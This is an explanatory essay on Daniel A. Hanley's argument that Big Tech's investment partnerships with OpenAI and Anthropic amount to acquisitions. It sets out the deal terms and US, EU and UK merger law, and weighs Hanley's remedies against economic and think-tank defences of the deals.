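# Daniel A. Hanley's argument that Big Tech's AI partnerships are acquisitions in all but name

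## The partnerships and the merger rules that apply to them

Since 2019, three of the world's largest technology companies have put tens of billions of dollars into two AI developers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In each partnership, the larger company supplies money and computing power in return for some mix of a stake, a share of revenue, rights to the technology and business for its cloud (the computers it rents out over the internet). None of the three bought its partner outright, and the deals have mostly stayed outside merger review, in which a competition authority examines a deal and may block it, attach conditions or undo it.

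Daniel A. Hanley, of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank in Washington, argues that Big Tech's AI partnerships give the investor much of what a takeover would, and that authorities should investigate them and undo the harmful ones. His staff page listed him as a senior legal analyst in September 2025. He has a management degree and a law degree from the University of Connecticut, and he writes about antitrust law and technology, legal remedies and political economy. Critics call such a deal a de facto acquisition, which is not a legal category. Whether the law covers one depends on the country and the detailed terms of the deal.

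### The three deals

The table gives the main terms as of early December 2026, with older dates marked. The Microsoft terms come largely from *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and from a Microsoft statement (2026) about the latest revision. Most of the Anthropic figures come from the final prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, as reported in Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

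| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 2019 | September 2023 | 2023 |
| Money invested | Over $13 billion | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Stake | About 27% (October 2025) | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Votes and board | No right to appoint a director (March 2025); right to a non-voting observer, December 2023 to July 2024 | Non-voting shares | Non-voting shares |
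| Exclusivity | Ended April 2026 | None: rival clouds also sell Claude | None: rival clouds also sell Claude |
| Technology rights | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 | Resells Claude for a fee | Resells Claude for a fee |
| Cloud spending the developer has promised | An extra $250 billion (October 2025) | At least $110 billion, 2026 to 2036 | At least $121.3 billion, 2026 to 2033 |

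The table omits how much of each investment came as cloud credits, meaning computing time on the investor's own machines instead of cash, because the published figures do not show it. The CMA listed Microsoft's payments without separating credits from cash, and Amazon accounts for its $18 billion by the securities it received. Among Anthropic's backers, the chip company Broadcom is a clear example of payment in kind. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $42 billion loan agreement that covers only the rent on Broadcom's equipment and never pays out cash.

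Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an amount in March 2021 that the CMA withheld, and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA put the total for those three rounds at $13 billion, so the March 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion. Microsoft added another undisclosed sum in October 2024.

Microsoft received an unusual stake in return. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the subsidiary that took the investment was a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit, which also ran the subsidiary. Mathews (2024), in *The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet's AI alliances*, put Microsoft's stake at 49 percent. Microsoft could vote on little more than the usual protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 agreements let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but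 it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right. Microsoft obtained the right to a non-voting observer only after the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

The contracts gave Microsoft more than its stake did. For years, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and OpenAI had to host all its models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, notably for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. OpenAI kept the right to use its own technology, and each company paid the other a share of revenue.

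These terms have since loosened considerably. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, which let it take an order before OpenAI could go to another provider. Microsoft remained the sole host of OpenAI's API, the service other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

The larger change came with the recapitalisation of October 2025. OpenAI's for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit kept control. Microsoft received a stake worth $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent on what Converge Digest calls an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts securities that can be converted into shares as if they already had been. The 27 percent is not directly comparable with the earlier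 49 percent, which was a claim on capped returns. OpenAI announced that Microsoft's right of first refusal had ended and that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and API until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived.

Six months later the companies dropped those rights too. Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, although they normally reach Azure first, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share through 2030, up to a total cap and regardless of progress towards AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate as 20 percent. The background to the agreement was a plan by Microsoft's rival Amazon to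 invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows Microsoft. In April Microsoft described itself as "a major shareholder" without naming a percentage, so the 27 percent figure may be out of date.

Anthropic, by contrast, took money from two competing cloud companies almost from the start. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed a month later to invest $2 billion, with $500 million due up front. Google had paid $300 million for about a tenth of the company earlier that year, according to the brokerage Webull.

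The sums were much larger in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), which draws on the companies' filings, reports that by the end of June Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion into its non-voting preferred stock. Anthropic had another $15 billion available under a financing facility. Google committed up to $40 billion in April, $30 billion of it dependent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). Rijo found that the milestones include revenue targets, which are blacked out in the published contracts. Google then bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing on November 19.

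Neither investor can outvote any other shareholder. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its first public filing for the listing, describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, reserved mainly for "strategic business partners". These shares generally convert to voting stock only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A company formed by Anthropic's seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Google had no board seat or observer in early 2025, according to court disclosures that the investment platform Allocations cites.

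The investors also face ownership limits, but these restrict them less than they appear to. Amazon can convert its remaining notes only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Its other shares evidently took it past that figure, and Lichtenberg writes that Amazon "chose not to waive" the limit for the listing, which implies that it could have. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Fortune reports that Google's limit is 15 percent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains that if Google's purchase at the listing had exceeded a contractual threshold, the excess would have become a loan.

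The commercial ties are stronger than the governance rights. Anthropic must make minimum cloud payments even if it doesn't use the computing. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of cloud providers, which keep a fee and can see its prices. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

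### American law: reporting a deal and judging it

Under American law, whether a deal must be reported and whether it is legal are separate questions, and conflating them causes much confusion about these partnerships.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act governs whether these deals are legal. A challenger has to show that one company acquired all or part of another's stock or assets, and that in an identified market the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" means that a reasonable probability of harm is enough. The challenger does not have to show that the acquirer gained control. In *Big Tech-Small AI Partnerships*, Groza and Oudin identify this as the main difference from European law, and they thought it made the United States the more promising place to bring a case.

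Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are stock whether or not they carry votes. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI before October 2025 is harder to classify as stock because the subsidiary was not a corporation, but the word "assets" is broad enough that it may cover the interest. Groza and Oudin cite a case that treated an exclusive licence to distribute a television series, coupled with a 27.5 percent commission, as an acquisition of assets. Microsoft's exclusive licence and revenue share looked fairly similar to that arrangement, though the non-exclusive licence it has held since April 2026 looks less similar.

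Section 7 exempts anyone who buys stock solely as an investment and does not use it, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition. A holder without voting rights has an obvious claim to this exemption, but a challenger could use the words "or otherwise" to argue from supply contracts or access to a partner's business information. Showing that Section 7 covers a deal is still easier than proving the deal's likely effect on competition, which the challenger must also do.

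Premerger notification comes from a different statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Companies planning a deal above a certain value, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts every year, must report it to the FTC and the Department of Justice and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. Whether the duty applies depends a great deal on legal form:

- In a corporation, what counts is the purchase of voting securities, meaning shares that carry a present right to elect directors. Non-voting shares do not trigger the duty, and convertible notes do not trigger it until they convert into voting shares.
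- In a partnership or limited liability company, buying an interest triggers the duty only if it gives the buyer control. The rules define that as a right to at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the business dissolves.

OpenAI's subsidiary was a limited partnership at first and a limited liability company from 2023. If Microsoft's 49 percent was a share of profits as the rules define it, it was one point below the 50 percent reporting threshold, and Microsoft could invest $10 billion without reporting it. This is an inference from a press figure, since the CMA's decision gives no percentage, and the calculation would be harder if the payout changed over time. OpenAI Group is now a corporation, so a large new purchase of its voting shares would fall under the ordinary rule. Anthropic has always been a corporation, but investments in it could also go unreported because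 they carried no votes. Vaithyanathan (2026) argues more generally in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that minority stakes, exclusive licences and computing commitments can provide much of what an acquisition would without triggering a duty to notify.

A deal that nobody had to report can still be illegal. Section 7 has no minimum deal size, and it applies to completed deals as well as planned ones. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the agencies can still sue over a deal they were notified of and let through. If a court finds a violation, it can order the deal unwound, for instance by forcing the sale of a stake.

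The classic example of a challenge to a minority stake predates the notification system. The chemical company du Pont bought about 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake broke Section 7 because it had given du Pont an advantage over other suppliers in selling paint and fabrics to General Motors. The government could therefore challenge a minority stake three decades after its purchase. Du Pont's position resembled that of a cloud company that owns part of its customer, though du Pont's shares carried votes and Amazon's and Google's do not.

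### Europe and Britain: how much influence counts

The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if the companies' turnover is large enough and one company gains lasting control of another. Control here means decisive influence, the ability to determine the other company's strategic decisions. The simple case is a majority of the votes, but Groza and Oudin describe two ways a company can have control in practice without one. A minority shareholder may cast most of the votes because few others attend the meetings. Or a company may depend so heavily on an investor that the investor can impose its will. In *Sollac/BAMESA*, the Commission found that a 30 percent shareholder had control; the shareholder also supplied key inputs and was a major player in the industry.

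OpenAI's reliance on Azure suggests that comparison, but Groza and Oudin noted that Microsoft's large economic stake came without matching governance rights. They thought it a stretch to claim that one non-voting observer could control a board. By then, the Commission had concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

British law starts lower down. The CMA works with three levels of influence:

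1. Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for instance by using a right to veto proposals. Policy here means its strategic direction and its behaviour in the market.
2. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy.
3. A controlling interest is outright legal control.

Reaching any of these levels can count as a merger, and so can moving up from one to the next. The CMA looks at shareholder votes, board seats, and financial or supply arrangements. In AI cases it has also considered computing commitments, distribution agreements and plans for future collaboration, and whether they make the developer so dependent on its partner that the partner can steer it. The CMA accepts that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control. Much therefore depends on its judgement, which matters because a company that already has material influence creates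 a new merger only if it gains at least de facto control.

Before the CMA can fully review a deal's effects, it must find a relevant merger situation. For that, the deal must involve influence over the target and pass a size test. One test is whether the target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, the threshold since January 2025. Another is whether the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK and the deal adds to that share. A newer test, introduced in January 2025, can cover a purchase by a company that already has a third of a UK market and £350 million of UK turnover. Under this test, the target must have some link to the UK but doesn't need to compete with the buyer.

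A time limit also applies, and it mattered more for Microsoft than the size tests did. The CMA can refer a completed merger for in-depth investigation only within four months of its completion or of the material facts becoming public, whichever is later. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. When the CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, it was too late to review that step, so the partnership could fall within British merger law only if Microsoft had later gained de facto control.

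## Hanley's case that the deals are acquisitions in substance

Hanley made his fullest case against the partnerships in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, an October 2024 report with Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European and transatlantic work. By then, authorities in Germany and Britain had each concluded that they could not review one of the deals. Von Thun and Hanley (2024) argued that the lack of a formal merger should matter little because the partnerships often involve stakes or long-term agreements that "can be tantamount to de facto mergers". The Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, supported the report.

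Other critics have used stronger words. In a 2023 article for The Hill, Steven Weber called Microsoft's investments in OpenAI "a de facto acquisition". The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* used the same phrase for Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's entire staff during the boardroom crisis of November 2023. Hanley doesn't use that phrase in either of his two joint pieces on the partnerships. He and von Thun credit the phrase "acquisition in all but name" to commentators and apply it to a different deal, in which Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer.

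Von Thun and Hanley write "can be" and never specify which partnerships amount to mergers. They come closest with Microsoft and OpenAI, and they see Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google as similar, though on a smaller scale.

In January 2024, before the report appeared, the institute joined several other groups in a letter asking the CMA to examine Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The British campaign group Foxglove claims in its announcement of the letter, *Microsoft’s “partnership” with OpenAI* (2024), that Microsoft was "actually calling the shots at OpenAI". The wording is Foxglove's, not Hanley's or the institute's.

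Much of the theory in the 2024 report comes from Hanley's earlier work, and the footnotes cite his 2022 law journal article, *Per Se Illegality of Exclusive Deals and Tyings as Fair Competition*, at several key points. (Under a rule of per se illegality, courts condemn a practice without weighing its effects case by case.) There he argued that an exclusive deal shuts rival suppliers out of the dependent firm's business and, when suppliers are few, can leave that firm short of what it needs. His argument is about exclusive contracts in general, so it cannot show how any particular AI partnership has worked.

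### From dependence to control

The argument in the 2024 report has four steps:

1. Developers of large AI models need computing power and capital that only a few companies can supply.
2. Those companies supply them in return for a stake, a lucrative cloud customer, and privileged or exclusive access to the developer's technology.
3. The developer then has little reason to compete with its backer, and the backer has little reason to compete with the developer.
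4. Because nobody has bought a whole company, authorities struggle to review the deal.

Von Thun and Hanley give the most evidence for the developers' dependence. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google held roughly two-thirds of the cloud market. Nvidia designed, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured, an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the most advanced chips. Microsoft had about $75 billion in cash and Google about $100 billion, and companies that rich can lose money on a speculative product for years. Meta, for example, had lost over $40 billion on its virtual reality division.

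They conclude that independent startups can hardly survive without an outside sponsor. They give no source for this, and market shares alone can't establish it, since a developer might still get three large cloud providers to compete for its business. Funding data lend the claim some support. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga* (2025), Big Tech companies provided two-thirds of the money that AI startups raised in 2023. That figure doesn't show how many of those startups could have raised the money elsewhere.

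The evidence for the exchange is good but uneven. Von Thun and Hanley wrote that OpenAI had to use Microsoft's Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. Their footnote cites an announcement in which OpenAI called Azure only its "primary" platform, but the CMA's later account of the contracts supports their claim. For Anthropic, they cite Amazon's announcement of the deal, which said Amazon's engineers and cloud customers would get privileged access to Anthropic's models. They saw no sign that Amazon was Anthropic's exclusive cloud provider, or that Google was the exclusive provider for Cohere, a Canadian developer. They acknowledged that many of the terms remained opaque.

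Some of the argument is out of date. Microsoft's exclusivity, the main example, ended in April 2026. But the combined funding from Amazon and Google for Anthropic has grown from the $6 billion discussed in the argument to about $51 billion.

The claim that the partners stop competing matters most for merger law, and von Thun and Hanley support it mostly by reasoning from incentives. They write that OpenAI has "little, if any, incentive to compete aggressively with Microsoft" if doing so would put Microsoft's money and computing power at risk. They also expect Microsoft to be reluctant to build rival frontier models after putting billions into OpenAI. Their one example is Cortana, a virtual assistant that Microsoft retired after launching Copilot, which is built on OpenAI's technology.

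Cortana's retirement is weak evidence. It came after the partnership, but that doesn't show that the partnership caused it, and a company would normally retire an older assistant once it had a better one to sell. Von Thun and Hanley don't give an example of Microsoft shelving a frontier model or OpenAI holding back a product for Microsoft's sake, either of which would be much stronger evidence.

Von Thun and Hanley also compare the partnerships to "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a potential rival and closes its product, and to "reverse killer acquisitions", in which the buyer abandons its own competing effort. Their examples include Meta's purchases of WhatsApp and Instagram and Google's purchase of YouTube. These fit the labels poorly because the buyers kept all three products going. They are better examples of a dominant company absorbing a possible challenger and keeping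 its product, which is arguably closer to what the two fear for OpenAI.

Von Thun and Hanley infer Microsoft's power over OpenAI largely from the size of its interest. According to press reports, Microsoft had a stake of close to 50 percent in the for-profit arm and a right to 75 percent of its profits. They write that this interest, combined with the companies' close collaboration, gave Microsoft "an unparalleled ability to shape" OpenAI's strategy, research priorities and even daily decisions. But they name no decision that Microsoft made or blocked, and a right to profits does not itself confer voting power. OpenAI's reliance on Azure supports the inference better, since an essential supplier can have leverage without any votes. The CMA eventually agreed with them in part. It accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, according to ITPro's *The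 CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

Von Thun and Hanley also describe harm to companies outside the partnerships. They think exclusivity probably raised prices by stopping other clouds from competing for OpenAI's business, but they give no price data. A backer that sees a new model early has a head start on its rivals. A cloud company that sells several developers' models could favour the developer it has invested in. Amazon, for instance, could promote Anthropic's models on Bedrock, its cloud service for using AI models.

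The warning about Bedrock is a prediction, and its precedents come from other markets. Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut rival search engines off from its search index if they used the index to build their own generative AI services. Hanley also wrote in 2020 about Amazon copying applications that competed with its own.

Von Thun and Hanley describe the move towards partnerships as "an apparent attempt to evade" merger review, and they infer this motive from timing. Authorities had become tougher on ordinary takeovers, and several deals had recently collapsed, including Nvidia's planned purchase of the chip designer Arm and Amazon's of the robot maker iRobot. But they cite no internal document showing the motive, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, before any of those deals collapsed.

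Their evidence that the form of the deals keeps authorities out is weaker than it looks. They give three main examples:

- Germany's competition authority could not review Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, because OpenAI had operated substantially in Germany only since 2023.
- The CMA dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's turnover was too low.
- The European Commission regarded Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but the deal fell below the EU thresholds, and a court ruling had closed the route by which member states might have referred it.

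In each case the obstacle was the small scale of the developer's business, and an outright purchase would have faced it too. The deal's form did matter when the Commission closed its merger inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, and form matters even more for premerger notification in the United States. Von Thun and Hanley don't discuss the duty to notify, which would have been their best example.

### What he asks authorities to do

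Von Thun and Hanley address governments and competition authorities in general and give the legal basis country by country. The table lists the demands that concern the partnerships.

| Demand | American legal basis | European and British legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate partnerships as mergers, and block harmful ones | Section 7 | EU Merger Regulation; UK Enterprise Act |
| Nullify exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition | Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act; Section 7; FTC Act; common carrier rules | Article 101 of the EU treaty; Chapter I of the UK Competition Act |
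| Separate cloud computing from AI | Section 2 of the Sherman Act; Section 5 of the FTC Act | Article 102 of the EU treaty, and similar national laws |
| Guarantee fair access to computing power | Common carrier rules; Section 2 of the Sherman Act; Section 5 of the FTC Act | Market investigations, where available; new EU rules for cloud computing |

Section 7 is the main tool for the FTC and the Department of Justice, though state governments and private parties can also sue under it. Von Thun and Hanley cite the du Pont judgment on minority stakes and the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines on how to assess them. Under the guidelines, the agencies ask whether the investor can influence the other company and whether the deal gives either company less reason to compete.

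The guidelines suit an argument built on incentives, but von Thun and Hanley stop after showing that Section 7 can apply to a minority stake. They don't define a market or estimate the competition lost through any one deal, and anyone challenging a deal in court would have to address both.

They thought a 49 percent stake in OpenAI would seem to justify an investigation in some European jurisdictions, "if not all". In Britain, they noted, the CMA associates material influence with holdings of 25 percent or more but can look at smaller ones. It investigated Amazon's purchase of 16 percent of the delivery company Deliveroo in 2020, for example, before approving it.

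They also want governments to change merger law where it proves inadequate. The EU could lower its test from decisive influence to material influence, perhaps only in certain sectors. Authorities everywhere could consider large transfers of data, mass hiring, and terms that push a company to use a particular technology. A lower test might not be enough alone, since Britain's did not bring Microsoft's influence over OpenAI under review in time.

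Authorities could also treat a partnership as an agreement between two companies, which Von Thun and Hanley say needs no new legislation. Article 101 and Britain's Chapter I ban anticompetitive agreements, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The two write that authorities could use such laws to investigate and "potentially unwind" partnerships.

This seems to be the most promising part of their legal case. An authority relying on these laws must show harm, but it does not have to show that anyone gained control, which merger reviewers have struggled to determine. Von Thun and Hanley say that the partnerships "appear to produce" the kinds of harm these laws address, such as coordination over output and technology, but they document no instance. They also concede that challenges to partial stakes under Section 1 are rare, because the plaintiff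 must prove actual adverse effects, while Section 7 requires only probable ones.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bans monopolisation, applies to a single company's conduct, but only if the company has monopoly power or, for an attempt, a realistic prospect of it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair methods of competition and does not require market power, but only the FTC can sue under it.

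A common carrier is a business, traditionally a railway or telephone company, that must serve all customers on fair and equal terms. Von Thun and Hanley argue that treating the tech giants as common carriers "would effectively nullify" deals that give certain partners exclusive or preferential access to computing power or data. American courts can impose the status without a new statute. Ohio's attorney general was suing to have Google declared a common carrier, and the Open Markets Institute supported the suit with a brief. Von Thun and Hanley accept that the idea is untested for technology companies.

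Common carrier duties would also change the partnerships less than their proponents suggest. The duties bind the supplier, so they could stop Amazon from reserving its best chips for Anthropic. It is much less clear how they would release a developer from its own promise to buy from only one cloud, such as the one OpenAI had made to Microsoft. They would not affect the investors' stakes.

Von Thun and Hanley argue that fair access would also make startups less dependent on Big Tech partners, because any developer could rent computing power on equal terms. Authorities in Britain, Germany and Italy can pursue fair access through market investigations, which let them impose remedies across a whole market without proving that any company broke the law. The EU has no such power, so von Thun and Hanley suggest legislation like the rules that opened up former telephone and energy monopolies.

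Their most drastic proposal is that authorities could force Big Tech companies to sell their cloud businesses. They also raise the possibility of separating AI models from operating systems, and chipmaking from cloud computing. They reason that a company that owns both the infrastructure and an AI business, or a share in one, will always be tempted to favour that business. If Amazon sold its cloud business, Anthropic's investor would no longer be its supplier, which would address Anthropic's dependence more directly than if Amazon sold its stake in Anthropic.

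Von Thun and Hanley prefer structural remedies like this because promises about behaviour are hard to monitor. Microsoft, for example, paid a €561 million fine in 2013 for breaking a commitment to offer Windows users a choice of browser. But in the cases they describe, a break-up remedies a proven violation, so an authority would first have to win a monopolisation or abuse-of-dominance case about the cloud, and they don't identify one that is ready to bring. EU law also generally allows a structural remedy only if no behavioural one would work equally well.

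They admit that time is another difficulty. The Commission took seven years to decide its Google Shopping case, and the appeals ended only in 2024. American monopolisation cases can take five years or more. Such long cases are hard to reconcile with their own warning that time to act on AI is running out.

Von Thun and Hanley demand that authorities "nullify" exclusive partnerships that unfairly limit competition, and they let the authorities decide which ones those are. Although these proposals are broad, they never call on Microsoft to sell its stake in OpenAI, or on Amazon and Google to sell theirs in Anthropic.

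### Hanley's later writing

Soon after the report, von Thun and Hanley published a short version for general readers, *It’s Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, on the website Inequality.org, and they also placed it in the magazine CounterPunch. They wrote that the tech giants were "rapidly co-opting" startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them capital and preferential access to computing power. The article does not argue in detail from merger law or claim that the deals amount to mergers. Its main remedies are common carrier rules and break-ups. Von Thun and Hanley present break-ups as a way to stop Big Tech from neutralising challengers through partnerships.

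In the Open Markets Institute's list of Hanley's work from late 2024 to mid-2025, everything on the partnerships is co-written. The solo pieces on the list cover other subjects, including Nvidia's bundling of its products and Apple's development of its own modem chip.

Hanley returned to remedies in June 2026 with *The Structural Directive*, which he wrote alone. According to the Open Markets Institute, he argues that the recent revival of antitrust enforcement will matter only if courts order break-ups and divestitures, instead of merely finding that a company broke the law. His position is firmer than the 2024 report's and concerns illegal monopolies in general.

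Hanley's most recent article on AI, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), opposes AI companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The companies wanted the exemption so that they could slow development together, as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Washington Monthly's summary of the article calls the request "a ruse". The exemption bears on the partnerships only indirectly. If broad enough, it could protect some of the agreements that von Thun and Hanley want authorities to challenge under the Sherman Act.

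## The case against treating the deals as acquisitions

Defenders of the partnerships agree with von Thun and Hanley that AI developers need more money and computing power than ordinary investors are likely to supply. But they think a tech giant that meets this need helps a new competitor enter the market, and that OpenAI might have stayed small without Microsoft. Other writers accept that the giants have power over developers but doubt that merger law is the right way to deal with it.

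### The economic defence

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes the fullest defence of the deals in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). His author's note names no funder, but the International Center for Law & Economics lists an earlier version of the article as its scholarship. The title alludes to a film in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, and Barnett thinks competition authorities are treating AI deals in much the same way.

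Barnett criticizes the theory of "monopoly leverage", which holds that a company dominant in one market, such as cloud computing, can use its position to take over another, such as AI models. Chicago school scholars replied decades ago that a monopolist can already charge the full monopoly price for its own product and cannot collect the same profit again at the next stage. On their view, if it expands anyway, it probably has another reason, such as lower costs. Barnett accepts one important exception, foreclosure, in which a company denies equally efficient rivals a vital input or a route to customers. His example is Microsoft's campaign against the browser maker Netscape.

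Barnett argues that the AI partnerships don't foreclose anyone, because developers usually deal with several large companies. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to supply ChatGPT to Apple, and it has rented computing power from Oracle, CoreWeave and Google. Microsoft has also backed other model developers, including Mistral and Inflection. Barnett thinks Microsoft is hedging because it doesn't know which part of the industry will make money.

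Barnett gets an important fact wrong, however. He writes that OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft non-exclusively, but the CMA found that the licence was exclusive, with some exceptions. Microsoft gave up that exclusivity only in April 2026, and Barnett's information stops at the end of 2025. His premise was therefore false for most of the period he discusses, although it is true now.

His investment figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. He counts 648 AI firms in the portfolios of 13 large technology companies, but he counts a firm once for each of its backers, so the developer AI21 appears five times. Most of the firms make applications or tools, and hundreds of small investments in such firms are little help in judging the effect of a few enormous investments in model developers.

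Barnett is more persuasive about what would have happened without the partnerships. OpenAI needed billions of dollars before it had a viable business, and venture capitalists might well have refused to provide the money. With Microsoft's help it overtook Google, whose researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Barnett says critics must describe a realistic way for an independent developer to have entered the market as quickly. If they can't, they are comparing the real world with an ideal one, which the economist Harold Demsetz called the "nirvana fallacy". Authorities that obstruct partnerships might also push AI development inside the tech giants, the only companies able to pay for it.

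Von Thun and Hanley's proposal for fair access to computing power is a partial answer, but it wouldn't supply the cash. In *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future*, Prasad Krishnamurthy, a Berkeley law professor with no part in Hanley's work, suggests a variety of competing ways to finance AI, including public-private partnerships. Neither reply shows that such money was available to OpenAI in 2019.

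By 2026 a leading developer could raise a great deal of money from other investors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed. Amazon and Google together have invested about $51 billion, even counting Google's later purchase at the listing, so most of the money must have come from others, including Microsoft.

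Another weakness in the idea of a division of labour is that the suppliers of capital and computing also make AI models. Alvaro Bedoya, then a member of the FTC, raised this problem at an event that Hanley's institute co-hosted. AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain an Emerging Oligopoly* recounts that he described big technology companies that own or control most of what AI requires, from chips to the user interface. Unlike a specialist supplier, a company that sells a competing model has mixed motives about helping its customer succeed.

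Barnett has good evidence against von Thun and Hanley's claim that OpenAI has little incentive to compete with Microsoft. In June 2025 the press reported that OpenAI was selling business versions of ChatGPT at a discount and taking customers from Microsoft. In December 2025 ChatGPT had about 75 percent of the American chatbot market, about eight times the 9.4 percent share of Microsoft's Copilot, so it is hard to describe OpenAI as holding back. These figures are less reassuring about the market as a whole, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's technology and the two products together had about 84 percent.

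Hanley could reply that the discounts came several months after Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity, as one would expect if the contract had been suppressing competition. He hasn't made this argument, and the timing of one price cut would be weak evidence for it.

### ITIF and the companies

An earlier defence directly addressed the British merger test. It came in December 2023 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that describes itself as independent and nonpartisan. In its *Comments to the UK’s Competition and Markets Authority*, which name no funders, the foundation argued that the Microsoft deal was not a merger, did not harm competition, and had benefits that would outweigh any harm.

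On the first point, ITIF reasoned that the two companies remained distinct because Microsoft had no "corporate control" over OpenAI. This part of ITIF's argument is weak because it overlooks material influence, which Microsoft later admitted to having.

ITIF's best evidence is that OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, without first discussing it with Microsoft. A subsidiary's board would hardly do that to its parent. However, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the staff before the board reversed itself, which is evidence against ITIF's position. According to Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other executives gave their views on who should sit on the new board. Because they gave views rather than choosing the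 directors, the episode seems to show strong influence but not control.

ITIF also argued that the deal could not have reduced competition between the partners, because Microsoft had no comparable product. Microsoft had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own AI projects over two decades and achieved little. Outside developers could use OpenAI's models directly, and Azure offered Meta's competing Llama 2. Von Thun and Hanley are concerned about the models that Microsoft might have gone on to build, but its poor record makes it less likely that the partnership displaced a successful model.

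The trial documents suggest that Microsoft had a different motive. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but wrote that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS", Amazon's cloud. Sharma takes this as evidence that Microsoft was protecting its cloud business. That motive fits the complaint about rival clouds better than the comparison with killer acquisitions, although any supplier would want to keep a promising customer away from a competitor.

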